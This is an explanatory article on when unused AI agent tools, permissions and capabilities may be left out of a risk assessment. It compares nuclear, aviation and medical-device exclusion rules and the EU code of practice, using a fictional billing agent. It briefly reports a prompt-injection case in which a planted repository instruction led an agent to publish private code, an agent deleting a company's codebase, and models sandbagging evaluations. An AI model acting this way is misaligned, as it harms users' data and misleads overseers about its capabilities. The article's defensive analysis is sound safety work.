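# When unused AI tools, permissions and capabilities can be left out of a risk assessment

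## What does it mean to leave an unused tool or capability out of a risk assessment?

A risk assessment of an AI system covers the harm the system could do, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. Assessors can't study every imaginable harm in full, so they have to leave some things out. A natural reason to leave out a tool, permission or capability is that nobody has seen the system use it. Whether that reason is good enough depends on what "unused" means in the case at hand, because people use the word for very different situations.

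The question comes up mostly with AI agents, which are AI models that act in steps towards a goal by calling tools. An agent often has far more access than its current task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where programmers keep their code in projects called repositories. If the user gives the assistant a broad access token (a string of characters that works like a key), it can use about 40 tools in every repository the user can reach, and 16 of those tools can make changes. It needs only two tools, both read-only, to summarise the open issues in one repository.

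In a fictional example, a company runs a billing agent that answers customers' questions about invoices and issues refunds. The agent has 12 tools, and its access token permits 40 different operations on the company's systems. Over ten weeks the company logged 10,000 runs, in which the agent used 9 of the 40 operations. Deleting customer records is among the 31 it never used. Whoever writes the company's risk assessment has to decide what to do about those 31. Deletion is a realistic worry. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that an AI agent deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025.

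### Hazard, risk, screening and exclusion

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) takes its safety engineering definitions from an international standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk is the combination of how probable the harm is and how severe it would be. The billing agent's permission to delete customer records is therefore a hazard even if a deletion is very unlikely, because likelihood is part of the definition of risk, not of hazard. Hazard analysis is the systematic search for ways a system could cause harm, and it comes before anyone judges how likely or severe each one is.

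The IAEA, the International Atomic Energy Agency, writes risk out as a set of triplets in its glossary of nuclear safety and security terms:

R = {(Sᵢ, pᵢ, Xᵢ)}

Here Sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and Xᵢ a measure of its consequences. If the company lists "the agent deletes customer records" with a very small p, a colleague can later dispute that value, but if the company leaves the scenario out of the set, there is no value to dispute. The same glossary also defines risk as the sum of each probability multiplied by its consequence. Under that definition, omitting a scenario has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, which few people would claim for an operation the token permits.

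Screening is a quick first test that decides which items get full analysis. The IAEA describes it as an early step that removes less significant factors, typically by using "very pessimistic hypothetical scenarios". If an item could do little damage even when everything goes wrong, a detailed study of it is unlikely to change any decision. Because the test is about what could happen, a record of what has happened plays no part in it.

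An exclusion is a recorded decision to leave an item out of the full analysis, along with the reason. Nuclear engineers treat this record as part of the assessment's output. *Screening and Prioritization of External Hazards*, guidance from the Electric Power Research Institute, starts from about 68 external hazards that might threaten a plant site and produces a list of those that remain, together with documentation of the screening. A hazard that nobody thought of has no such documentation, so calling it excluded would be misleading.

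Excluding a hazard from a risk assessment is different from reducing its risk or accepting it. In the usual process, as Feakins and colleagues describe it, engineers first try to eliminate the hazard. If they can't, they reduce the likelihood or severity of harm. A named "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. For example, a nuclear plant always carries some risk of a radiological spill, and an operator who accepts that risk has already assessed it.

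A developer who removes the delete permission from the billing agent's token eliminates that route to a deletion, and one who requires human approval for every deletion reduces the risk. A developer accepts the risk by working out how a deletion might happen, how many records it would destroy and how long restoring them from backups would take, and then deciding to tolerate it. A developer who writes "deletion: never used, not analysed" has instead excluded the risk from the assessment. Without an estimate of the risk, this developer has not accepted any particular amount of it. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, similarly has developers identify risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable and then mitigate those that are not, as separate steps.

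### What the agent holds and what the model can do

"Unused" can describe several kinds of thing, and it helps to have a separate word for each.

A tool is a function that an agent can call to read or change something outside the model, such as the billing agent's function for looking up an invoice by its number. A permission is an operation that a credential or account allows, such as deleting a customer record, whether or not any tool is meant to use it. The company can have 12 tools and 40 permissions because one tool may use several operations, and the token may allow operations for which nobody built a tool.

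Counting tools also misses untried ways of calling them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes between which tools a model can see, whether the current step requires a given tool, and what arguments the call contains, such as the recipient or the amount. Suppose the billing agent has issued thousands of refunds, all under $200. A $50,000 refund is as untried as deletion, but a list of unused tools would not include it because the refund tool is in constant use.

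The 40 operations may be an undercount, because the agent may hold more than the token. An agent's effective permissions are everything it could do with all the credentials it holds or can find, rather than what its documentation lists. Parkinson and colleagues point out that credentials stored inside tools, and tokens that the servers behind those tools retain, widen the gap between the access an administrator has issued and what the agent can cause to happen.

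The traditional remedy is least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the permissions its task needs. *SkillScope* (2026), a study of add-on "skills" for agents, shows that this rule is difficult to apply because the same action can be legitimate under one task and excessive under another. An unused permission may still be needed, since the billing agent might properly need to use deletion if a customer asks the company to erase her account. Parkinson and colleagues point out that frequent use of a permission is evidence that it is needed, but does not show whether it is safe to hold permanently.

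A capability is something a model can do under some achievable conditions. The billing agent's model can probably write a correct database command that deletes a record, and it has that capability whether or not anyone asks for the command. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) borrows a distinction from the philosophy of ability between generic claims, such as "Jian can hit a home run", and specific ones, such as "Jian can hit a home run on the next pitch". A statement about what a model can do in general is generic, while a statement about what the billing agent could do this afternoon with this token is specific. The specific statement can be false even when the generic one is true.

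A propensity is what a model tends to do when it has the choice. For example, the billing agent might usually ask a clerk before issuing a large refund, even though it could issue one without asking. An affordance is something in the model's surroundings that lets it act, such as a network connection to the customer database.

Definitions of "capability" vary. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, counts an agent's components and design as affordances and reserves "capabilities" for things like executing code or altering the agent's own permissions. Two assessments can therefore seem to disagree about a system's capabilities when they only define the word differently.

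### Four states that "unused" covers

The 10,000 logged runs contain no deletion of a customer record. At least four different states of affairs would produce that same log.

In the first case, the agent cannot delete because its token does not permit deletion and it has no other way to do it. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a credential withheld when an agent receives its task does not exist in the system, so nobody can misuse it, however clever the agent is. This is about as strong as a reason for exclusion can be, but the company must have checked the agent's effective permissions, since a permission missing from one token may be present in another.

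Alternatively, the ability is present but an enforced control blocks it. For example, the agent's token may permit deletion while the database rejects every delete request from the agent. Sandboxing is another such control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines as restricting a system's ability to affect the outside world directly, for instance by limiting its internet access. A control is enforced if it works whatever the model does. A line in the agent's instructions telling it never to delete anything is not an enforced control, because it relies on the model's propensity to obey. Even an enforced control covers only the routes that pass through it. Parkinson and colleagues, whose own design routes all of an agent's access through one gatekeeping component, call complete coverage the most demanding of their assumptions.

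The third possibility is that deletion is enabled but the agent has never called it. This is the billing agent's actual situation, as its token permits deletion and no control blocks it. Such an item is usually called dormant, meaning present and usable but not observed in use over a stated period. Here the company has only the log as evidence.

A capability can also be latent in the model. The billing agent's model might be able to write a persuasive fraudulent email or find a flaw in payment software, even though nobody at the company has asked it to. A list of its tools and permissions would not include either skill. Finding such capabilities takes elicitation, which is deliberate work to bring out the most a model can do through prompting, tools or further training. Even then, a weak test result does not rule out a capability, because the system may be performing below its real capabilities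 in the evaluation, which Bengio and colleagues call sandbagging.

An item can also move between these states quickly. An administrator can turn a blocked deletion into an enabled one in a few minutes by loosening one database rule, and the change doesn't alter the log of past runs. If an assessment excludes an item as "not used" without recording which state it was in, a later reader can't tell whether such a change matters.

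### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes more carefully what a system can do. It distinguishes three sets of potential behaviours, which differ in the affordances they assume.

Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. A chatbot stored with nothing running still has the absolute capability to chat. Contextual capabilities are what the system could do right now with the affordances it has. A system that has the skills to browse the web but no internet connection has the absolute capability to browse, but not the contextual capability. Reachable capabilities include the contextual ones and whatever else the system could do after using its current affordances to gain more.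 The paper's example is GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, which might be unable to add two six-digit numbers by itself but with web access could find a calculator and get the sum right.

A system's contextual capabilities are a subset of its reachable capabilities, which are a subset of its absolute capabilities. Giving the system more affordances expands its contextual and reachable capabilities but doesn't change its absolute capabilities. During training, a model that learns offline from a fixed body of text may gain a great deal of absolute capability while still being able to do almost nothing in its current context.

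Sharkey and colleagues distinguish all of this from behaviour, which is what a system does. The billing agent's log records behaviour, and it covers only part of the contextual set. Deletion is also in the contextual set, because the agent could do it today. If one of the 12 tools can read a shared folder, and somebody has left an administrator's password in a file there, then everything the administrator can do is among the agent's reachable capabilities. These capabilities appear nowhere in the 12 tools or the 40 operations, so an assessor who starts from the list of 40 and crosses out 31 would miss them.

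An exclusion can therefore rest on a claim about any of these sets, and some claims hold for longer than others. "The agent cannot do this in its present deployment" holds until somebody changes the deployment, which is presumably why Sharkey and colleagues want an audit of every proposal to change a system's affordances. "The model cannot do this under any conditions" would still hold if the agent were given a new tool or a token with broader permissions, but it is much harder to establish, and further training could make it false. "The agent has not done this" describes only past behavior, not capability.

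*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which uses the same definition of affordances, recommends asking whether the intended task needs each one. On the agent's first day, before there is any log to check, the company could ask whether the task needs the ability to delete.

### Why assessors screen, and what worries their critics

The first reason to screen is to save time. The billing agent's 40 operations are manageable individually, but harm often comes from combinations, such as reading a customer's details and then sending them somewhere. Forty operations make 780 pairs and 9,880 sets of three. At one hour each, assessing the pairs alone would take one person about 20 working weeks, twice as long as the agent has been running. Most of that time would go on combinations that are unlikely to cause harm, such as reading one invoice and then another.

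A long list can also hide serious risks. If the loss of all customer records is on line 412, between two formatting errors, the manager who signs the assessment may well not notice it. According to the IAEA, assessors screen out lesser factors so that they can concentrate on greater ones. The European Commission's chapter similarly makes the degree of scrutiny proportionate to the risk.

AI developers already leave things out of risk assessments. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) criticizes current methods for often relying on selective testing and undocumented assumptions about which risks matter. If this criticism is right, a ban on exclusions would lead to the same omissions, but without a written record. The paper proposes searching for hazards by examining aspects of the system, including its capabilities, knowledge of particular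 fields and affordances. Under that method, the assessor would list deletion because the agent can do it, and would have to give a reason for removing it from the list.

The opposing worry is that non-use describes only the past. The 10,000 runs reflect the requests that customers happened to send over ten weeks, to one version of the model with one set of instructions. Even if all of that stays the same, how much a long record of zero uses can prove is a statistical question. If the conditions change, the old count may have little bearing on what happens under the new ones.

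Someone may also change them on purpose. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows them. In the GitHub example, as Parkinson and colleagues report, a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. The agent did not need the private repositories for its task, but its token gave it access to them. The IAEA's glossary notes that security specialists can very rarely put a number on likelihood, because it usually depends on human decisions rather than random processes. A frequency measured during ordinary billing work is therefore a poor predictor of what an attacker will try.

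Feakins and colleagues make a related objection to developers who call a system safe because they tested it and found nothing wrong. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that test planes not crashing is only one part of the case. The billing agent's log is similarly limited evidence. Nobody at the company made a decision that kept the customer records safe during those ten weeks, and the token would have allowed the deletion on any day.

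## On what grounds do older safety fields allow a hazard to be excluded?

Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and medicine were deciding what to leave out of safety assessments long before AI agents existed. Their regulators and standards bodies wrote down which reasons for excluding a hazard are acceptable and what a developer has to show for each one. Most of the reasoning applies to AI agents too, but the numbers don't, because the harms in those fields are usually far worse than a lost customer database. The billing agent's unused permission to delete customer records is a fair test of that reasoning.

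### Nuclear waste: too unlikely or too minor

Some of the most explicit rules concern Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US Department of Energy (DOE) planned to bury radioactive waste. To get a licence, DOE had to estimate the radiation dose that people nearby might receive over the next 10,000 years and beyond. Anything from an earthquake to a bad weld could affect that estimate, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US nuclear sites, limited what the estimate had to cover.

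The rules apply to "features, events, and processes". DOE's *Yucca Mountain Repository SAR*, the safety analysis report in its licence application, gives a waste container as an example of a feature, magma entering the repository as an event, and the slow corrosion of a container as a process.

One ground for exclusion is low probability. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Limits on performance assessments* (2010), the US Department of Energy must leave out events with an estimated chance of less than one in 100 million per year (its assessments "shall not include" them). That limit is equivalent to a chance of about one in 10,000 over 10,000 years.

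A higher limit applies to two narrower assessments, one of groundwater contamination and one of people accidentally drilling into the waste. In those, DOE must also leave out events with a chance between one in 100 million and one in 100,000 per year. An event at the top of that range has nearly a 10% chance of happening within 10,000 years. The main assessment of doses to people nearby still includes such an event. Leaving an event out of one assessment under these rules therefore doesn't remove it from the others.

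The other ground is low consequence. DOE need not evaluate the effects of a more likely event if the results for the first 10,000 years "would not be changed significantly" without it. Leaving the event out must therefore make no significant difference to the estimated dose at any time in that period, but the regulation sets no numerical threshold for "significantly". A companion section, which FindLaw reproduces as current to January 2025, requires a technical basis for either including or excluding an item. It also requires a detailed evaluation of any item whose omission would significantly change the size or timing of people's exposure.

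The Environmental Protection Agency has a parallel rule with the same lower limit. In the text reproduced by J. J. Keller (2025), DOE "shall" consider anything more probable than that limit for use in the assessments, apart from stated exceptions, so it cannot exclude a hazard just because the hazard is somewhat unlikely.

### How the Department of Energy applied the rules

Before it excluded anything, DOE revised its list of candidates several times, and the list grew from 328 items to 374. It had compiled the original 328 for an earlier stage of the project, using an international database, brainstorming by specialists and diagrams of how the repository might change. It also commissioned a separate list, which analysts made by dividing the repository's functions into smaller and smaller parts, and compared the two to look for gaps.

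DOE recorded a decision for every item and, if it excluded the item, the ground. It excluded items because their probability was low, because their consequences were low, or because a regulation had already settled the matter. It excluded "social and institutional developments" on the third ground. Where an event had a range of possible probabilities, DOE compared the mean of the range with the limit.

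Some items looked extremely unlikely, but DOE couldn't support a probability estimate well enough to exclude them on the low-probability ground. It instead judged their consequences qualitatively, taking into account that it did not expect them to happen, and excluded those that would make no significant difference to the results. This is a sensible way to avoid presenting a guess as a measurement. However, DOE recorded these exclusions under "low consequence", which could easily lead a reader to conclude that the event would be harmless if it happened. A company that borrows the method should record both that it considers the event unlikely and that, taking this into account, it expects no significant effect on the results.

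The company's logs can't justify excluding deletion as too unlikely. One in 100 million per year would be an absurd standard for a billing system, so suppose the company settles for one in 1,000 per year. The agent makes about 52,000 runs a year, so the chance of a wrongful deletion in any single run would have to be below about one in 52 million. Ten thousand runs without a deletion are far too few to establish that. DOE had no record of Yucca Mountain's next 10,000 years either, but to assess volcanoes it could use the region's volcanic rocks, some of them from the Miocene, which began about 23 million years ago. The company has ten weeks of logs and no comparable theory of when its model deletes things.

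Low consequence looks like a more promising ground for exclusion. If the company makes hourly backups, its staff have practised restoring them, and none of the agent's credentials can reach them, a mass deletion would lose an hour of work and cause some embarrassment. Leaving it out may then not change the assessment much. A colleague can check each of those conditions, and should also check how long the company keeps the backups, since nobody may notice one missing customer record for a year.

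A minor event can be part of a serious sequence, and the Yucca Mountain rules cover sequences as well as single events. After screening the 374 items one by one, DOE grouped the surviving events into scenario classes and screened those by the same criteria. In the billing agent's case, the agent might issue a fraudulent refund and then delete the record of the customer who received it. Either step alone might look tolerable, especially with a cap on refunds and good backups, but the deletion makes the fraud much harder to find.

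Many of DOE's exclusions depend on the repository's design, and DOE listed the design parameters that somebody has to control for those exclusions to hold. A similar list would be useful in an AI risk assessment. If the company excludes deletion because the database rejects delete requests, the record should name the database rule and the person responsible for it.

One of DOE's exclusions is less convincing. DOE excluded "inadequate quality control and deviations from design" on the grounds that management systems would keep operations within the conditions it had analysed, though it recognised that poor quality control could significantly affect those conditions. It did separately analyse containers that fail early because of manufacturing or handling defects. Still, a commitment to quality control is a weak reason to leave the possibility of poor work out of the analysis. For the billing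 agent, the equivalent would be to exclude a misconfigured token because the company has a procedure for configuring tokens.

The developer also doesn't have the final say on exclusions. The NRC review plan for Yucca Mountain directs agency staff to check the technical basis for them and to watch for cautious-looking assumptions that lower the estimated risk. For example, suppose the evidence indicates that a faulty delete command would erase all 100,000 customer records. An assessor who instead treats every number from 1 to 100,000 as equally likely appears to allow for more uncertainty, but cuts the expected loss in half.

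Nobody has tested DOE's exclusions against a working repository. Power Magazine's *NRC Completes Yucca Mountain Safety Evaluation Report* says that NRC staff recommended against authorising construction because of land and water rights, not the screening.

### Reactors and fuel plants

ASME/ANS's *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024), published by two American engineering societies, covers nuclear power plants. Such an assessment begins with initiating events, which are disturbances that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or the loss of outside power. Analysts can screen out an initiating event if it is rare enough, but how rare it must be depends on what would follow. They are much less willing to drop an event that would let radioactive material bypass the containment building, because that building is the plant's last barrier.

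Operators of new nuclear reactors also work from a shared list of hazards. NRC rules require the holder of a combined licence, which covers both building and running a reactor, to upgrade its risk assessment every four years. Each upgrade must cover the initiating events in the consensus standards that the agency has endorsed, so a plant that has never had a burst pipe still has to consider one. For AI agents, a comparable list might include "deletes data", "sends data outside the company" and "spends money". A developer would have to address each entry even if the agent's log showed no such action.

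Under eCFR's *Performance requirements*, facilities that handle nuclear fuel must limit the risk of every "credible high-consequence event", such as one that exposes a worker to a radiation dose of 1 sievert or more. The operator must add controls until the event is highly unlikely or its consequences are less severe.

Under this rule, an event's low likelihood has to come from the controls. Only an event that isn't credible needs no controls. Deletion by the billing agent is credible, since the token permits it and an agent at another company has already deleted a codebase. If losing the records would be serious, the company would have to do something about the permission, even after ten weeks without incident.

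### Aviation: code that cannot run

Aircraft software often contains code that a particular aircraft never uses. A supplier may sell one program for several models and switch some functions off in each. Under DO-178C, the airborne software standard that the American body RTCA published in 2011, the rules for unused code depend on why it is there.

Dead code is in the software by mistake. It traces to no requirement and can't run in any configuration of the aircraft's computer. Developers are still supposed to remove it, because its presence shows that something went wrong in development and a later change might make it reachable. They are also supposed to work out whether removing it means they have to repeat any tests.

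Deactivated code is included on purpose and traces to a requirement. Some of it should never run in the current product, such as unused functions in a library. The developer has to show by analysis and testing that this code cannot run inadvertently. Other deactivated code runs only in certain configurations, such as when a technician sets a particular option. The developer has to test this code in those configurations and show that it stays off in all others.

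DO-178C also has a broader term, extraneous code, for anything that traces to no requirement, whether or not it can run. This is the closest match for the billing agent's delete permission, which nobody asked for and which came with a broad token. In one respect the permission is worse than dead code, because it works and dead code can't run. An aviation assessor would tell the company to remove it.

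If customers sometimes ask the company to erase their accounts, deletion does have a requirement behind it, and the permission should resemble code that runs only in certain configurations. The agent could receive a token that permits deletion only after a clerk has verified an erasure request, and only for that customer's record. The company would then have to test erasures and show that the agent can't delete anything at other times, which it can't show with the current token.

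None of this depends on how often the code has run. Aviation does use probabilities for whole aircraft systems, and Wisakanto and colleagues cite a requirement that catastrophic failures have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. But DO-178C doesn't let developers infer a failure rate for software from how carefully they developed it. Software vendors reason in a similar way when they label a known flaw as not exploitable in their product because an attacker can't reach the faulty code. Leftover code can also be dangerous. It contributed to the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 and to the trading firm Knight Capital's losses in 2012.

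### Medical devices: outside the review, but not ignored

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some products that are only partly medical devices. For example, a phone app might calculate insulin doses and also keep an exercise diary. The FDA must review the calculator before it goes on sale, but the diary may not count as a medical device.

The FDA's 2020 guidance on multiple function device products calls the calculator a "device function-under-review" and the diary an "other function". The agency doesn't review the diary itself, but it expects the developer to assess whether the diary could affect the calculator's safety or effectiveness. For example, the diary might use up the phone's memory and delay a warning about low blood sugar, or pass a wrong body weight to the dose calculation. If the diary could make the calculator riskier or less accurate, the developer has to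 address this in the submission. The guidance encourages developers to keep the functions as separate as they can, which makes the assessment easier.

A hazard can also be excluded because it is out of scope. The diary stays outside the review because of how the law divides up products, not because anyone has found it harmless. Wisakanto and colleagues warn about a similar move in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The people writing one may choose a convenient context that is narrower than the system's real deployment, and so exclude some of its risks.

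Suppose the company assesses the billing agent only for answering questions about invoices and lists deletion as an "other function". Under the FDA's approach, it would have to ask whether deletion could affect the answers. It could, because the agent needs the customer records to answer anything. The two functions also share a model and a token, so an instruction hidden in an invoice query could trigger a deletion. If a separate program with its own login handled deletions and accepted commands only from a clerk, the company could reasonably leave that program out of the agent's assessment and assess only the connection between the two.

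### Dropping hazards by likelihood

Two well-developed methods for deciding which hazards get attention differ on whether likelihood should count. One of them, probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), underlies the nuclear rules. It became prominent in aerospace during the Apollo programme, as Wisakanto and colleagues recount, and later spread to nuclear power and the chemical industry.

In its simplest form, an analyst takes an initiating event, lists the safeguards that would have to fail before it caused harm, and multiplies:

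F = f × p₁ × p₂

Here F is how many times a year the harm happens, f is how many times a year the initiating event happens, p₁ is the chance that the first safeguard fails, and p₂ is the chance that the second fails given that the first has. An analyst who has many such sequences can rank them by frequency and severity, study the highest-ranked and drop those below a cut-off.

Suppose the billing agent receives 20 messages a year containing a malicious instruction to delete records, and obeys one in 100 of them. That makes 0.2 deletions a year, or one every five years. The company then adds a clerk who must approve every deletion and who misses one bad request in ten. The estimate falls to 0.02 a year, or one every 50 years, and a manager might decide that this is rare enough to drop. (All of these numbers are made up.)

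The calculation assumes that the clerk is as likely to catch the messages that fooled the agent as any others. But a message that fools the agent may well convince a person too. If the clerk misses half of those messages, the estimate rises fivefold to 0.1 a year. Under the NRC review plan, reviewers look for this kind of mistake by asking for a technical basis or a worst-case bound wherever an applicant has neglected a correlation.

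An agent's failure rate is also hard to estimate. An analyst can estimate a power grid's failure rate from the known failure rates of its transformers and breakers. But Wisakanto and colleagues point out that nobody can break a modern AI model down into such parts, and that its developers may change its behaviour with every new release. They compare the task to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

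Their version of PRA for AI therefore requires less precision. Assessors place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. In the clerk example, a band from 0.01 to 0.1 per year includes both 0.02 and 0.1, so the mistake about correlation would not change the result. Broad bands don't help if nobody knows whether attackers will send 20 messages a year or 20,000.

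The framework also treats tests of a model as lower bounds on what it can do. In a step that goes further, called bottleneck analysis, the assessor raises each capability or affordance to its maximum plausible level. For the billing agent, the assessor would assume a model that writes flawless delete commands and a token that works on every record, and then ask what harm could follow, even though no deletions have been observed. The assessor still considers likelihood later, when ranking the risks.

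### Keeping unlikely hazards in

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which leaves likelihood out of the search for hazards. In her view, many accidents happen when each part works as its designers intended but the combination is dangerous. Failure rates are little help in assessing such accidents, and software often has no meaningful failure rate.

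An STPA analyst first lists the losses that people want to avoid and the states of the system that could lead to them. Then the analyst draws the system as a set of controllers giving commands, and considers how each command could be unsafe. The method has four standard possibilities. For the billing agent's delete command, they might look like this:

- The agent gives the command when it shouldn't, and erases a customer who only asked for a copy of an invoice.
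- The agent doesn't give the command when it should, and keeps the data of a customer who is entitled to have it erased.
- The command comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and erases a customer before the agent has paid her refund.
- The command stops too soon, and removes the customer's name but leaves her card details.

The analyst turns each unsafe command into a constraint, such as "the agent must not delete a record without a verified erasure request", and then looks for ways the system could violate it. The analyst does not exclude a command because it seems improbable, so a finding of "never used in 10,000 runs" has no role in identifying the hazard.

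Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapted STPA to agents built on large language models (LLMs). In their example, a calendar agent has three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email. A user books an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the colleagues to explain, mentioning the appointment. There is no attacker, and every tool works as designed. An assessor who studied only the unused tools would miss this leak, because it comes from tools that the agent uses every day.

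To find such problems, the developers list everyone the agent affects, including people who never use it, and what each of them values. For each value, they identify a possible loss, such as a leak of private information, and ask what behaviour of the agent could cause it. From this they derive a requirement, such as keeping private details out of notification emails, and translate it into a precise rule about which data may go to which tool. A component outside the model checks each tool call against the rules before it runs, and either allows it, requires the user's confirmation or blocks it. The rules can also require a call, such as an email to every attendee after a change.

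The paper tested this idea on a formal model of the system rather than a working agent. A program called Alloy searched every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. It quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were absent, but none when they were applied. The rules still allowed harmless sequences, such as rescheduling an event and telling the participants. The search is much stronger evidence than a clean log, because it also covers sequences that no user has requested. But the result covers only those three tools, not any added later, and only sequences up to that length. It also holds only if the labels that mark data as private are correct.

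The adaptation is less strict than it first looks, because after listing the possible losses, the developers decide which are "important enough to address". This screens losses by importance rather than frequency. The paper later says that developers can fit their rules to the severity and likelihood of the risks they are prepared to accept. Likelihood therefore affects the choice of how much of the agent's freedom to give up, but not what gets onto the list.

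A defender of PRA would say that teams can't avoid judging likelihood, because a team that refuses to estimate it will probably rank its constraints by instinct anyway. A defender of STPA would reply that an invented probability is also instinct, expressed as a number. Doshi and colleagues add that a persistent attacker may need only one success, so lowering the chance of success per attempt may not be enough.

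Removing something like the delete permission takes a few minutes, while a decent estimate of how often the agent would wrongly delete records could take weeks and would still be doubtful. There seems to be little reason to estimate the likelihood first. PRA is more useful when the control is expensive, for example if the company would have to pay a clerk to read every outgoing email. The company then needs some idea of how much harm the clerk would prevent, and a rough range with its assumptions written down is better than nothing.

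### The grounds compared

| Ground for exclusion | Where it appears | Proof it demands | Can the developer of an AI agent supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too unlikely | Yucca Mountain rules | An estimate below a limit set in advance, with a technical basis | Rarely. Logs are short, models change and attackers choose what to try. |
| Too minor | Yucca Mountain rules | Evidence that leaving the item out would not significantly change the result, alone or in a sequence | Often, for reading public data or making small, capped payments. For deletion, only with tested backups that the agent can't reach. |
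| Not credible | US rules for nuclear fuel facilities | A convincing case that the event could not realistically happen | Not for an operation that the agent's token permits. |
| Switched off | DO-178C, for deactivated code | Analysis and tests showing that nothing can set it off inadvertently | Yes, if a control outside the model blocks every route. An instruction to the model is not enough. |
| Serves no requirement | DO-178C, for dead and extraneous code | None would be enough, because the remedy is removal | The developer should remove the permission. |
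| Outside the scope of review | FDA guidance; Yucca Mountain rules | A rule that sets the item aside and, for the FDA, an assessment of its effect on the functions under review | Sometimes, if the functions are properly separate. It is hard when they share a model and a token. |
| Loss not important enough | Doshi and colleagues' version of STPA | A judgement about what the affected people stand to lose | Yes for trivial losses, but not for the loss of all customer records. |
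| Never used so far | None of these rules, as a ground by itself | – | A log is easy to supply, but it has to support one of the other grounds. |

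## What may AI developers leave out under current law and their own safety frameworks?

Governments and AI companies have begun to set rules for what a risk assessment must cover. The most detailed legal text for developers of advanced models is the Safety & Security Chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many different tasks. The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign the Code can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed. xAI signed only the Safety & Security Chapter. Meta isn't on the list of signatories, so it has to show compliance another way.

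The safety chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most advanced ones. The AI Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The experts who led the drafting assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the chapter.

If the company with the billing agent built it on another firm's model, the model's developer has to do the assessment, not the company. Under the chapter, the developer should consider the software that other people will put the model into, as far as it can reasonably foresee this. It can't ignore what the model might do with tools merely because its customers supply them.

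### What the Code lets a developer skip

Because the Code ties scrutiny to the size of the risk, developers may document smaller risks more briefly. They also don't have to repeat an earlier assessment that still fits the model. They will often have to use state-of-the-art methods, but a simpler method is enough if it can show that a systemic risk is "conclusively ruled out". For example, a model that can't write a working ten-line program, even with expert help, probably doesn't need an elaborate test of whether it can hack into a bank.

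"Conclusively" sets a high standard, but the European Commission gives no numerical threshold for it. Neither a log showing that a capability went unused nor a poor test result is enough on its own to show conclusively that a model lacks that capability.

A risk can also fall outside the chapter because it isn't systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. One company losing its customer records would not normally qualify. But if 50,000 companies run agents on the same model, and one hidden instruction makes all of those agents delete records, the model's developer would find it much harder to argue that the risk is too local to need assessing.

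Four risks must always be assessed:

- helping people to carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, or causing accidents of these kinds
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions

For each of these systemic risks, the developer must define measurable levels of risk based on what the model can do, including at least one the model hasn't reached. Even if a model has never manipulated anyone, for example, its developer must define how much ability to manipulate would be too much. For other systemic risks, a developer may use different criteria if such levels don't suit the risk.

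The Code lists access to tools as a possible source of systemic risk, along with computing power and connections to physical systems. These items are listed because the model has access to them, however rarely it uses them. The Code also asks developers identifying risks to consider how adoption and research are likely to develop, so low use today is a poor reason to omit a tool that thousands of customers may adopt next year.

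### Safety margins and changed conditions

The Code requires developers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for tests that didn't reveal everything the model can do, for later improvements in its capabilities and for people getting around the safeguards. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

Suppose a developer treats a score of 60% on a hacking test as dangerous, and its new model scores 52%. If outsiders raised the scores of its earlier models by about ten points after release, by finding better prompts and tools, then 52% is too close. The developer should treat the model as dangerous or find stronger evidence that it isn't. (These numbers are made up.)

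Under Measure 7.2 of the Code, a developer must send the EU's AI Office a report before releasing a model. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. If the explanation depends on the model having no internet access, the report should list internet access as one of those conditions, which makes the exclusion much easier to check later. The fact that a model has never used a tool is a weak reason to exclude it, because a developer who doesn't know why the model never used the tool can't say what would make it start.

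Under Measure 7.6, the developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The Code's examples include:

- one of the conditions named in the report has come about
- the model has gained access to additional tools, further training or more computing power for each answer
- people have started to use the model differently or build it into different systems
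- a serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one

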